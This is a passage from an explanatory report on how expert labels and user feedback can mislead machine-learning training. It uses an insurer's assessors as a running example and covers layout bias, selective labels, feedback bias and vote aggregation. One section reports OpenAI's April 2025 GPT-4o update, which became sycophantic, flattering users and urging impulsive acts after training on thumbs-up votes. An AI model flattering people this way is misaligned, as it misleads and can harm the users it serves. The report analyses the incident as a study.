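| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

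The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, probably because labellers can finish a tweet there with one click, while separate screens make them decide on each question. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the least effort.

They then trained a separate model on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a small language model by today's standards. The layout affected the models' predictions as well as the labels. On offensive language, the predictions of the single-screen model agreed less with those of the other four models (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than those four agreed with one another (0.86 to 0.90). The effect on measured performance was smaller. Against the pooled labels from all five layouts, the single-screen model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive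 and inoffensive tweets) of 77%, while the others reached 79% or 80%.

None of the layouts reveals the true rate of offensive tweets, so we can't tell from the experiment which one misled people. The direction of the effect isn't predictable either. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, 40% of labels were "offensive" with the single screen, compared with 34% or 35% with two screens. A company therefore has to test its own layout rather than look up the safest one.

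Suppose the insurer shows the same 20 claims to all 200 assessors. It asks half of them "Should we refer this claim?" and the other half "Is this claim safe to pay?". The first group refers 15% of claims, and the second refers 20% by answering "no". Each rate is based on 2,000 judgements. If these were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 percentage points. But each assessor makes 20 of the judgements, and a strict assessor will tend to be strict in all of them. If two judgements by the same assessor have a correlation of 0.1, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 and the standard error becomes about 2 points. The 5-point difference would still be hard to explain by chance.

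### Fatigue and caution

Tired people choose the answer that takes less effort. If "pay" takes one click and "refer" opens a form, experts will all lean towards "pay" as they tire. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that labellers became significantly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on, though the effect was small. The tweet experiment may show the same effect, since people found offensive language in 59.0% of tweets when they judged it in their first pass and in 54.4% when they judged it in their second. Kern and colleagues mention fatigue as one possible explanation for the problems with the second-pass labels, but people may also have grown used to the language, because both passes used the same tweets.

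If every assessor works through the same list in the same order, they will all refer too few of the claims near the end. Giving each assessor a different random order spreads the missed referrals across all claims, although the overall referral rate will still be too low. It also lets the insurer measure the effect by plotting the referral rate against a claim's position in the queue.

Caution instead pushes grades toward the middle of the scale. People who grade letters from 1 to 5 often save the 1 and the 5 in case a worse or better letter turns up. Five letters that deserve 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 might receive 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The average is 3 either way, so a manager who compares average grades won't notice the problem. But a model trained on these grades can't distinguish a poor letter from a disastrous one, and a rule that sends every letter graded 1 to a supervisor will never apply. Similar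 caution may explain why the beginners among the Copenhagen radiologists almost never named infection as a cause, but so may inexperience. The insurer can test for this caution by mixing in a few plainly disastrous letters, such as one addressed to the wrong customer, and counting how many assessors give them a 1.

### Knowing how the claim turned out

A company that wants labels quickly may ask its experts to label old cases, whose files often show how they turned out. An insurance assessor who has read that a plumber later admitted to inflating bills will find the plumber's handwritten receipt suspicious, even though it would have seemed ordinary when the claim arrived. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, which means that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was.

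All the assessors can see how each claim turned out, so their labels agree. The assessors also look more accurate than they could have been when the claim was first decided, which leads the company to overestimate human performance. Their labels draw on the investigator's report, which the model won't have for new claims, so the model learns to treat weak clues as strong ones. To measure the effect, the company can give a random half of the assessors files that stop at the date of the original decision.

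Knowing the outcome is a problem when it influences a judgement that is supposed to reflect only what people knew earlier. Using the outcome itself as the label is different, and often a good idea.

### What the labelling screen leaves out

Although old files can reveal too much, labelling screens more often show experts too little. The hospital study by Lebovitz and colleagues gives a clear example. It covered five diagnostic tools that did well in published tests but disappointed in practice. The researchers sat in on 31 meetings about AI tools and conducted 22 interviews. The managers they followed were mostly radiologists, so they could judge both the tools and the labels.

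The managers started with a score called the AUC, the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The developers of a mammogram tool reported 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists achieved. The managers looked closely at the radiologists' part in the developers' work only after the disappointing trials. They found that these radiologists had judged each mammogram without the patient's earlier images. Skipping those images counts as malpractice in ordinary clinical work, but the developers had withheld them so that the radiologists and the software would work from the same input.

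Lebovitz and colleagues generalise from such discoveries by distinguishing "know-what", the conclusions that experts can state, from "know-how", the practices that make those conclusions dependable, such as comparing old scans or asking a colleague. Labels contain only know-what, so a tool can match them almost perfectly and still be unfit for the work. The managers eventually came to doubt their own department too. When a tool for estimating children's bone age disagreed with the hospital's radiologists, one manager admitted, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are."

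The argument about what a score means is persuasive, but the study covers one department and can't show that missing know-how caused the poor trials. A table in the paper lists biopsy results as the answer key for the mammogram tool, and biopsies or a physician's diagnosis after a year for a breast ultrasound tool. These were the two best answer keys of the five, yet both tools disappointed. The hospital's own answer key may partly explain this, since a manager said the radiologist had been wrong in many of the mammogram cases. The future of both tools remained uncertain, while the three tools with answer keys based on opinion went forward. The managers thought existing methods of measuring brain tumours were so bad that almost anything would help, and the chest X-ray tool would only reorder the queue.

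*The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes the mammogram case differently from the earlier table. In the paper, radiologists who saw a single mammogram supplied the labels that were treated as correct. In the table, the tool was compared against those radiologists, who had to work at a disadvantage. Both versions make the tool look better than it is, but for different reasons.

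If an insurer's labelling screen omits notes of phone calls, all 200 of its assessors may refer claims that a call has already explained. A company can check for missing context like this by giving half its experts only the labelling screen and the other half the full file, then comparing their labels.

### When outcomes can replace opinions

When experts' opinions are unreliable, it sometimes works to train the model on what happened instead. Biopsies can settle many arguments about breast cancer, and later heart attacks revealed the doctors' errors about testing. For predicting storm damage, Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that developers can use insurance claims and government payouts. These data are less objective than they sound, because payouts depend on adjusters, who may all tend to pay too little for some kinds of damage, such as wet carpets.

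Many judgements have no outcome to check them against. For example, experts have no agreed standard for where a brain tumour ends. In other cases the outcome is expensive to obtain or slow to arrive. Most patients never have a biopsy, and a patient who gets worse and goes to another clinic can look like a success in the first clinic's records. One hospital manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to discover that a negative breast scan was wrong, but the follow-up in the hospital's own trials lasted three months. Outcomes may also exist only for the cases that experts chose to examine. Mullainathan calls this the selective labels problem in *Misuses of Machine Learning in Health Policy*.

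Choosing to predict a convenient outcome can introduce bias even when no expert mislabels anyone. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a program that American health systems widely used to find patients who needed extra help. The program predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, and that choice biased its scores. Because access to care was unequal, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

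*Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) warns that models can reproduce and even magnify similar faults in records of illness. The insurer's investigation verdicts are comparable, because "cleared" may mean that the customer was honest or that the investigator ran out of time. Still, assessors and investigators probably make different mistakes, so comparing their judgements can expose errors that neither group would notice.

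### Who the labellers are, and how much carries over to experts

Labellers' beliefs can also lean in one direction. *Bias in Data Annotations* (Demartini) summarises work with about 600 American crowdworkers, in which people who voted Republican were more likely to believe statements by Republican politicians. Findings on demographic traits are less consistent. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) reviews some studies in which gender or race made a clear difference to labels and others in which it made little or none. First language has mattered in several studies, including one in which non-native speakers of English labelled fewer tweets as hateful. A trait becomes a source of shared bias when nearly everybody on the team has it. A company can look for such effects by comparing the labels that different groups give to the same items, provided the groups are large enough.

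Most of this evidence comes from crowdworkers, and much of it concerns whether a text is offensive. Kern and colleagues note that questions of opinion are more sensitive to wording and order than questions of fact, so a claims assessor checking whether a policy covers burst pipes should be harder to sway than a crowdworker judging whether a tweet is offensive. But choosing "refer" is partly a matter of opinion, and assessors who label after a day's work have as much reason to save clicks as anyone. The mechanisms probably apply to experts too, but the percentages may differ, so a company should run these tests on its own staff.

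Expertise can make shared errors harder to see. Beck warns that treating experts' labels as a gold standard leads to overreliance and "bias-blind spots". A company that would doubt an odd answer from 200 strangers might well trust the same answer from 200 assessors.

### One example in five offices

Suppose the insurer's head office writes a new guideline and uses the flooded kitchen claim as its example of "refer". Head office chose that claim because the policy was three weeks old and the customer had only a handwritten receipt, but assessors remember only the receipt.

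Suppose investigators have fully checked 1,000 claims and found that 10% deserved referral. Of these 1,000 claims, 100 have handwritten receipts, and 10 of those 100 deserved referral. Before the guideline, each assessor correctly labels 80% of the claims with handwritten receipts and 90% of the others. Afterwards, each assessor refers 95% of the claims with handwritten receipts, whatever else is in the file, and treats the others as before. Assume that, apart from this habit, the assessors make errors independently.

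| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten receipts: correct labels | 80% | 14% |
| Handwritten receipts: two assessors agree | 68% | 90% |
| All claims: correct labels | 89% | 82% |
| All claims: two assessors agree | 81% | 83% |
| All claims: kappa | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The 14% consists of the claims deserving referral that the assessor refers (95% of 10) and the sound claims that the assessor still pays (5% of 90). Kappa rises by much more than raw agreement because the assessors now refer more claims, and the extra claims they refer are the same ones.

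The new guideline looks like a success on a dashboard that tracks agreement. Comparing offices doesn't reveal the problem either, because all five received the guideline on the same morning and their referral rates rose together. If head office had sent it to two offices first, their referral rate would have jumped from 19% to 26% while the rate at the other three stayed the same.

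## Whose feedback is collected, and what does it leave out?

Even if the insurer withdraws the bad example, repairs its labelling screen and records only correct judgements from its assessors, its data can still mislead. Nobody comments on most letters or investigates most claims, and the few that get attention differ from the rest.

### Correct clicks, wrong total

The assistant drafts 1,000 letters, and 100 of them contain an error. Assessors can rate each draft with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but they don't have to. Errors annoy them, so they flag 40% of the wrong letters. They have little reason to click when a letter is correct, so they confirm only 5% of those. The company gets 40 flags and 45 confirmations. Every click is correct, but 47% of the rated letters (40 of 85) contain an error, compared with 10% of all the letters.

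If the company knows how often people respond to each kind of letter, it can undo the distortion by dividing:

**wrong letters = 40 / 0.40 = 100, right letters = 45 / 0.05 = 900**

The clicks alone aren't enough to estimate those response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, point out that such data give two counts, but there are three unknowns: the error rate, the response rate for bad outputs and the response rate for good ones. All of the following would produce the same 85 clicks.

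| Letters that are really wrong | Share of wrong letters flagged | Share of right letters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 40% | 5% |
| 500 | 8% | 9% |
| 955 | 4.2% | 100% |

To find out which row is true, somebody has to check letters drawn at random, whether or not anyone clicked on them. Say a senior assessor checks 200 and finds 20 wrong, of which colleagues had flagged 8, and 180 right, of which they had confirmed 9. That gives response rates of 40% and 5%. It also gives the error rate directly, and more precisely, because 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true flagging rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%. (How large such samples should be is a matter for the discussion of supervision.)

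The response rates are useful for weighting the clicks in later training, as long as people's habits don't change. Suppose that next month the flags drop from 40 to 20. Either the assistant has improved and only 50 letters are wrong, or the assessors are tired of flagging. The confirmations barely help to tell these cases apart, because the company should expect about 48 of them in the first case and 45 in the second. To find out which has happened, the company needs a new random sample.

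Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, tested whether a reasonable guess about response rates could replace the sample. They took a public collection of language-model answers, treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, and simulated users who respond more often when dissatisfied. By that standard 62.5% of the answers were good, but the estimate from the simulated votes was 26%. Weighting the votes so that each topic counted in proportion to its share of traffic reduced the error from 36 percentage points to about 25. Most of the error remained because dissatisfied users also responded more often within each topic.

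The researchers then added two assumptions, that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. The estimate rose to 55%, with a plausible range from 38% to 72%. The guess of 7% was exactly in the middle of the range from which the simulation drew the basic response rates, 2% to 12%, and a real company may not guess so well. When the simulated users responded equally often whether or not they were satisfied, the corrected estimate was 12.5 points off, while the raw votes were only 2.5 points off. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking the result against a small set of answers that people have judged.

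### The office that reports and the office that doesn't

Suppose two offices, Leeds and Bristol, each send 1,000 letters containing 100 errors in total. Leeds assessors report and correct 60% of the errors in their letters, and Bristol assessors 10%. Of the 70 corrections available for training, 60 come from Leeds.

Leeds mostly handles burst pipes, while Bristol mostly handles storm damage. Leeds assessors also dislike the apology at the start of each letter and delete it while correcting other things. After training, the assistant writes better letters about pipes and nearly the same letters about storms, and it stops apologising to customers of both offices. A manager who counts flags takes this to mean that Leeds has six times as many errors, and mistakenly sends help there.

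The company could weight each correction by the inverse of its office's reporting rate. A Leeds correction would then count 1/0.6, or 1.67 times, and a Bristol correction ten times, so that each office would contribute a weighted total of 100. But any oddity in one of the ten Bristol letters would also count ten times. By a standard formula, the 70 weighted corrections carry about as much information as 34 with equal weights. Weighting also can't make up for a kind of error that Bristol never reports.

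In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that answers clinicians' questions about patient records at an academic medical centre. Between September 2025 and April 2026, clinicians left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. After the researchers removed duplicates and incomplete entries, 878 votes remained. Residents, who are doctors in training, used the system often but cast only 21 of these votes, while registered nurses cast 189.

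Those who voted may also have had different standards. In the cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians who gave reasons complained of false statements and missing details, such as a patient's pacemaker. Unell and colleagues suggest that a general summary may be enough for a nurse practitioner's work. But the two groups asked different questions, so the physicians may have received worse answers. Either way, a hospital that trained a model on the unadjusted cardiology votes would have four votes from nurse practitioners for every one from a physician, and the model would learn that general summaries are acceptable.

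Another AI model may not be a good substitute for the missing votes, because it can miss improvements that users asked for. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that language models that could use feedback from users resolved 9% to 32% more cases than models without it. But when other language models compared the answers, they often picked the ones written without feedback.

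### Outcomes that an earlier decision hides

Missing feedback on letters can still be collected, because someone can go back and read them, but the missing information about decisions may never have existed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Defendants who stay in jail have no such outcome, and they are not a random sample, because the judge had reasons for jailing them.

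The insurer likewise learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if investigators look into it. *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020) examines a few million claims at one insurance company. Each year investigators formally investigated fewer than 1% of claims, so more than 99% had no label. They found fraud in fewer than half of those they investigated.

*An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (2023) includes a target that separates fraudulent claims from all the others, putting uninvestigated claims in the same class as those that investigators cleared. This is convenient, but it mislabels every fraud that nobody investigated. If 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and investigators check 100 claims and find 40 frauds, the other 160 frauds go into the training data as honest claims. Four out of five frauds then carry the wrong label. The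 mislabelled frauds are mostly the ones that didn't look suspicious, so the errors don't cancel out, and the model learns to overlook frauds of that kind.

Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a model would do better than the staff. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that the officers granted, he could check its decision because the company knew whether the customer repaid, but he had no outcome to check when the model would have granted a loan that the officers refused. For the insurer, the unknown cases are claims that assessors paid but the model would refer. If there are 50 of these, the model might catch anywhere from none to 50 extra frauds, and it is impossible to work out how many from the old files alone.

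Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way round this by using the differences between decision-makers, in a method they call contraction. Applied to the insurer, it works like this:

1. The company finds an assessor who refers many claims, say 200 out of 1,000. Investigators check them all.
2. It finds a second assessor who refers only 100 out of 1,000 similar claims, of which 35 turn out to be fraudulent.
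3. The model picks the 100 most suspicious claims from the first assessor's 200. Their outcomes are already in the files.
4. If more than 35 of those are fraudulent, the first assessor's referrals narrowed down by the model beat the second assessor's judgement.

The comparison is fair only if the two assessors receive the same kind of claims, for example because software assigns them at random. It also never tests the model on the 800 claims that the first assessor paid. D'Amour describes newer work that uses a trial in which staff get AI advice on randomly chosen decisions. The trial can measure exactly how much the advice improves staff decisions, assuming that an outcome depends on the decision and not on how somebody reached it. For a model acting alone, the trial gives only a range, though a narrower one than contraction does.

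Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients with uncertain neurological recovery, where treatment had made it impossible to observe what would otherwise have happened. The study keeps real outcomes and expert guesses separate when it evaluates a model. This seems wise, because if the insurer mixed the two, a model could score well by agreeing with the guesses.

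### Retraining on cases the model chose

Once a model decides which claims investigators see, its mistakes start to affect which cases are missing from the data. If it gives low scores to claims with doctored photographs, investigators never open those claims, no new examples of that fraud reach the training data, and the next version gives them low scores too.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated this in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, using claims with two characteristics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Both characteristics contributed to fraud with a weight of 1, and the insurer had to learn these weights from 1,000 investigations. When it always investigated the claim with the highest predicted fraud probability, it picked a claim with both characteristics at their maximum every time. Such claims show only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1.5 and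 0.5 give the same sum as 1 and 1, and the estimates settled on wrong values that more investigations of the same kind wouldn't have corrected.

The researchers then made the selection partly random. A claim with twice the predicted probability of fraud was twice as likely to be investigated, but any claim could be. Over 50 runs, the estimates converged on the true weights. This result comes from simulation. Revelas and colleagues offer a conjecture, not a proof, about when it holds in general.

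Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove how bad retraining can get. Their example can be pictured as lending to two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. The larger group contains nine out of ten applicants. The model has a single adjustable number, and raising it increases the model's confidence in the smaller group and reduces its confidence in the larger. With data on everyone, the best setting is zero, which treats both groups alike.

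Suppose the number starts slightly above zero and the model lends only to the group it favours. All of those customers repay, so retraining raises the number. The same happens in the next round, and the number rises as high as the program allows. The model then gives nine out of ten applicants almost no chance of repaying, and since it never lends to them, nothing in its data contradicts this. Nobody's behaviour has changed. The model in this example is unusually crude, so the example shows what can happen but not how often.

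Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data and making pessimistic assumptions about their outcomes, within limits the company considers plausible. In a lending simulation, this came close to the results of training with every outcome known. Someone has to set the limits, though, and if they are wide, the method guarantees little.

### Records that someone kept for another purpose

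Large organisations often use records already in their databases as labels instead of asking experts. Hospitals, for instance, have millions of diagnosis codes. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* (Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2016) explains why these are poor labels. Coders usually assign them afterwards from the patient's notes, and hospitals use them for billing, so the codes tend to reflect what brings in payment as well as what is wrong with the patient. Two patients with the same illness may get different codes, and coding practice changes over time. The review discusses an older edition of the codes, but the conflict between billing and diagnosis doesn't depend on the edition.

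Johnson and colleagues distinguish incorrect data from imprecise data, which are accurate but record something slightly different from what the model is supposed to learn. For example, a billing code for diabetes may be proper but not equivalent to a diagnosis. One partial solution is to train a model on cases whose records are strong evidence by themselves, such as treatment with insulin, and then use it to classify the others.

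Missing entries are also a problem. Doctors often skip a test when they expect a normal result, so a blank in the database often reflects a doctor's opinion. If engineers fill it with the average of the patients who were tested, they use data from sicker patients to describe healthier ones. Extracting only the numbers can also remove context. For example, a potassium level may look alarming because the blood sample was spoiled. A nurse would see the comment saying so, but a program given only the numbers would classify the patient as in danger.

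The insurer's payment system has a code for the cause of each loss. Suppose that in March head office asks staff to record leaking washing machines under "appliance" instead of "escape of water", because a different team pays those claims. A model trained on the whole year's data would be learning from an apparent sharp fall in leaks in spring that was caused only by the change in coding. The assessors would have made no errors, and they would score full marks on a check of whether they followed the coding instructions.

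### Learning the office instead of the claim

When offices have different habits, a model can score well by using the office a claim came from. Suppose fraud is equally common in Leeds and Bristol and each office handles 1,000 claims, but Leeds refers 300 of them and Bristol 100. A model that uses only the office and gives Leeds claims a higher score has an AUC (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance) of 0.66 for predicting referrals, although it has learned nothing about fraud.

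Deleting the office name from the data may not help, because a model can infer the office from the customer's postcode, the letter template or the scanner's image quality. A better check is to calculate the AUC within each office, where the office-only model gives every claim the same score and so its AUC drops to 0.5. The company can also train on four offices and test on the fifth.

The user's role and department, together with the choice of language model, predicted the hospital votes better than the question did. Unell and colleagues trained simple models to predict, before the system had written its answer, whether the user would reject it. A model that used only the text of the question had an AUC of 0.618. A model that used only the user's role, their department and which of two language models would answer had an AUC of 0.715. Adding the question to those three inputs raised the AUC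 only to 0.719.

This doesn't prove that departments judge the same answer differently. Their questions differ in difficulty, and staff rejected 47% of answers from one of the two language models but 26% from the other. With so few votes, the prediction models may also have learned little from the wording of questions. None of this matters for predicting who will be unhappy, which was the researchers' aim. But if the hospital used the votes to teach a system what a good answer is, the system would partly learn which department was asking, because case managers rejected 65% of answers and staff in one cardiovascular clinic rejected 4%.

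### When users' votes made ChatGPT more flattering

OpenAI had a well-known failure with votes of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

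OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' votes sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The votes probably contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations.

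Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. None of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision. It has since said that it will hold back a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good.

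The voters were members of the public, not experts, and they were judging conversations about their own lives. An assessor rating a letter to a customer has less reason to enjoy flattery. But assessors may well reward whatever saves them work at the time, such as a confident letter that needs no editing, since the customer's complaint goes to someone else weeks later. The insurer would also have the same problem as the trial, because if it trains its assistant on thumbs ratings and then uses thumbs ratings to judge the new version, it can't discover that the ratings were wrong. OpenAI attributes the failure to what voters like rather than who votes, so a higher response rate alone would not have prevented it.

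### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random review: experts judge items drawn by chance | Gaps caused by who clicks and by what the model selects | Errors the reviewers share; rare problems that a small sample misses |
| Response weighting: each judgement counts in inverse proportion to the response rate | Known differences in how often groups respond | Groups that never respond; wrong guesses about the rates |
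| Quotas: a minimum number of judgements from each office and role | Domination by a few keen offices | People's choice of which items to judge within their quota |

Random review has the best evidence, much of it from the IRS, the American tax agency. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, report that the agency audited about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year, although the number was falling. The agency used these audits to estimate total underpayment and to train the model that picks suspicious returns. It did not train that model on the far larger number of audits of returns that already looked suspicious. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) also trained on random audits, using 71,900 of them although 791,900 targeted audits were available, because only the random ones represent all taxpayers.

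Random audits cost money and inconvenience honest people. Henderson and colleagues estimated how much by using data from the random audits of 2006 to 2014 to simulate what would happen if the agency could afford only 600 audits a year. In every version of the simulation, the audits in the first two years were chosen at random.

| How later audits were chosen | Unpaid tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Audits that found under $200 |
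|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| The same, with about 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

Picking a small share of returns at random removed most of the error, and the difference in tax found between the first two rows was within the statistical uncertainty. Always picking the top returns also found plenty of tax, which seems to contradict the simulation by Revelas and colleagues. This is probably because real tax returns vary a great deal and the predictions were imperfect, so even the top choices included many kinds of taxpayer, whereas in the simulation an identical top claim was always available. How much detection suffers therefore depends on how varied the cases are, but the insurer's top-scored claims are not a reliable basis for estimating how common fraud is.

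There is less evidence for quotas. Unell and colleagues suggest seeking more feedback from groups that seldom respond, but they didn't test this. A quota of 50 judgements from Bristol would stop Leeds from dominating, but Bristol assessors could meet it by judging only the 50 easiest letters.

The insurer can avoid this by having software choose the letters at random within each office and role. It might send assessors 1 in 20 letters from Leeds and 1 in 5 from Bristol, where it has less feedback. When it estimates its overall error rate, it then counts each reviewed Leeds letter 20 times and each reviewed Bristol letter 5 times. The insurer set these rates itself, so it doesn't have to guess who tends to click. The weights remain correct only if assessors review the letters they receive, so the insurer has to give them time to do it.

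## How should conflicting labels be combined?

Suppose the insurer sends each of 10,000 old claims to three assessors. On many of them, two assessors click "refer" and the third clicks "pay". Engineers usually want one answer per claim, so they combine the three labels into a consensus label, commonly by counting votes.

### Majority vote

If each assessor labels 80% of claims correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

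**0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%**

If five assessors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. Now take three assessors with the same individual accuracy, two of whom learned the job from the same colleague and always make the same mistakes. When there are only two possible answers, those two always give the same label, so the third can never change the result. The vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single assessor, although the company has paid for three labels.

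Voting also gives skilled assessors too little weight. If one assessor is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right on only 79% of claims, so the company would do better to ignore the two weaker assessors.

### Weighing the votes

Call the good assessor Ella and the other two Farid and Grace, and assume that half of all claims deserve referral. Ella clicks "refer" on a claim, and Farid and Grace both click "pay". There are two ways this can happen:

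- The claim deserves referral, so Ella is right and the others are both wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- The claim is sound, so Ella is wrong and the others are both right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The probability that Ella is right is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although she lost the vote. Her label multiplies the odds in favour of her answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the others divides them by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Six independent assessors like Farid would have to disagree with her to outweigh her label.

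This calculation requires everybody's accuracy, which the company doesn't know. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate it from the labels alone. They had patient records in mind, where nobody may ever learn the true answer. Their method describes each labeller by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label for each true answer. A cautious payer of claims might have this one:

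| True answer | Clicks "refer" | Clicks "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 70% | 30% |
| Pay | 5% | 95% |

When this assessor labels a claim "refer", the odds that it should be referred rise 14-fold (70/5). A "pay" label lowers those odds only about threefold (95/30), a difference that a single accuracy figure can't show.

The method works in rounds:

1. Take the majority vote on each claim as a provisional answer.
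2. Compare every assessor's labels with the provisional answers to estimate the confusion matrices, and count how common each answer is.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer on each claim, as in Ella's case.
4. Go back to step 2, now counting a claim with an 80% probability of deserving referral as 0.8 of a "refer" and 0.2 of a "pay". Stop when the numbers no longer change.

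Suppose Ella, Farid and Grace label 1,000 claims, and their votes fall exactly as their real accuracies imply. They all agree on 340 claims. Ella stands alone against the other two on 180, Farid on 240 and Grace on 240. The estimates then develop like this:

| | Ella's accuracy | Farid's and Grace's accuracy | Chance that Ella is right when she stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, from the majority vote | 82% | 76% | 31% |
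| One round later | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| Five rounds later | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| End | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The majority vote at first makes Farid and Grace look more accurate than they are, because their own labels count towards the majority. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". It takes hundreds of rounds to get from the third row to the last, but a computer finishes them in a moment.

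The method can identify the good assessor from how often each pair of assessors agrees. Ella agrees with each of the others on 58% of claims, while Farid and Grace agree with each other on 52%, barely above the 50% expected if they labelled by coin toss. One good assessor and two poor ones would produce that pattern.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tests the Dawid-Skene method in a simulation with 12 labellers, two of them adversarial. All 12 missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, while majority vote and a vote weighted by each labeller's overall reliability each recovered 79.4%. Its lead narrowed to 3 to 3.5 percentage points when no labellers were adversarial and they made both kinds of error at equal rates. The simulated labellers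 had fixed error rates, as the method assumes, so its advantage may be smaller with real staff.

### Where the weights go wrong

With 200 assessors and two possible answers, the insurer has to estimate 400 error rates. If an assessor labels 50 shared claims and five of them deserve referral, the estimate of how well that person catches bad claims is based on only those five. *AGORA* (2026), a mathematical study of how to combine ratings from AI judges, confirms that the error in these estimates is part of the method's overall error whenever the number of items is limited. It also shows that when quality is continuous, as it is for a letter, sorting it into classes can make Dawid-Skene less accurate than a plain average, even with unlimited data.

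Ella, Farid and Grace would also give the same labels if every true answer were the opposite and Ella were right 10% of the time and Farid and Grace 40%, so the labels alone can't determine which version is correct. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) therefore requires somebody to name at least one labeller who is known to be informative. Starting from the majority vote usually identifies the correct version, provided that most labellers beat chance.

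Correlated errors do more damage. Suppose five Leeds assessors learned from one manager and always give the same label, which is right 70% of the time. A Bristol assessor, who is right 90% of the time, disagrees with them. Treating the five as independent means multiplying the odds by 0.7/0.3 five times, which gives an 88% probability that Leeds is right. But the five labels represent only one opinion, so the probability that the Bristol assessor is right is 79%. The full method does even worse because it has to estimate each assessor's accuracy from the labels. Since the Leeds assessors always agree, it estimates that they are nearly perfect and that the Bristol assessor is less accurate.

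In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. In one of their cases, every judge is better than chance, yet a method that assumes independence keeps getting a fixed share of labels wrong however many judges vote, while a method that allows for the dependence gets almost none wrong. Their method includes a term for each pair of judges who tend to agree. With six language models as the judges, it beat the older methods on three real tasks. Colleagues with the same training and guideline seem likely to cause the same problem, though estimating a term for every pair among 200 assessors would require a great many claims labelled by more than one assessor.

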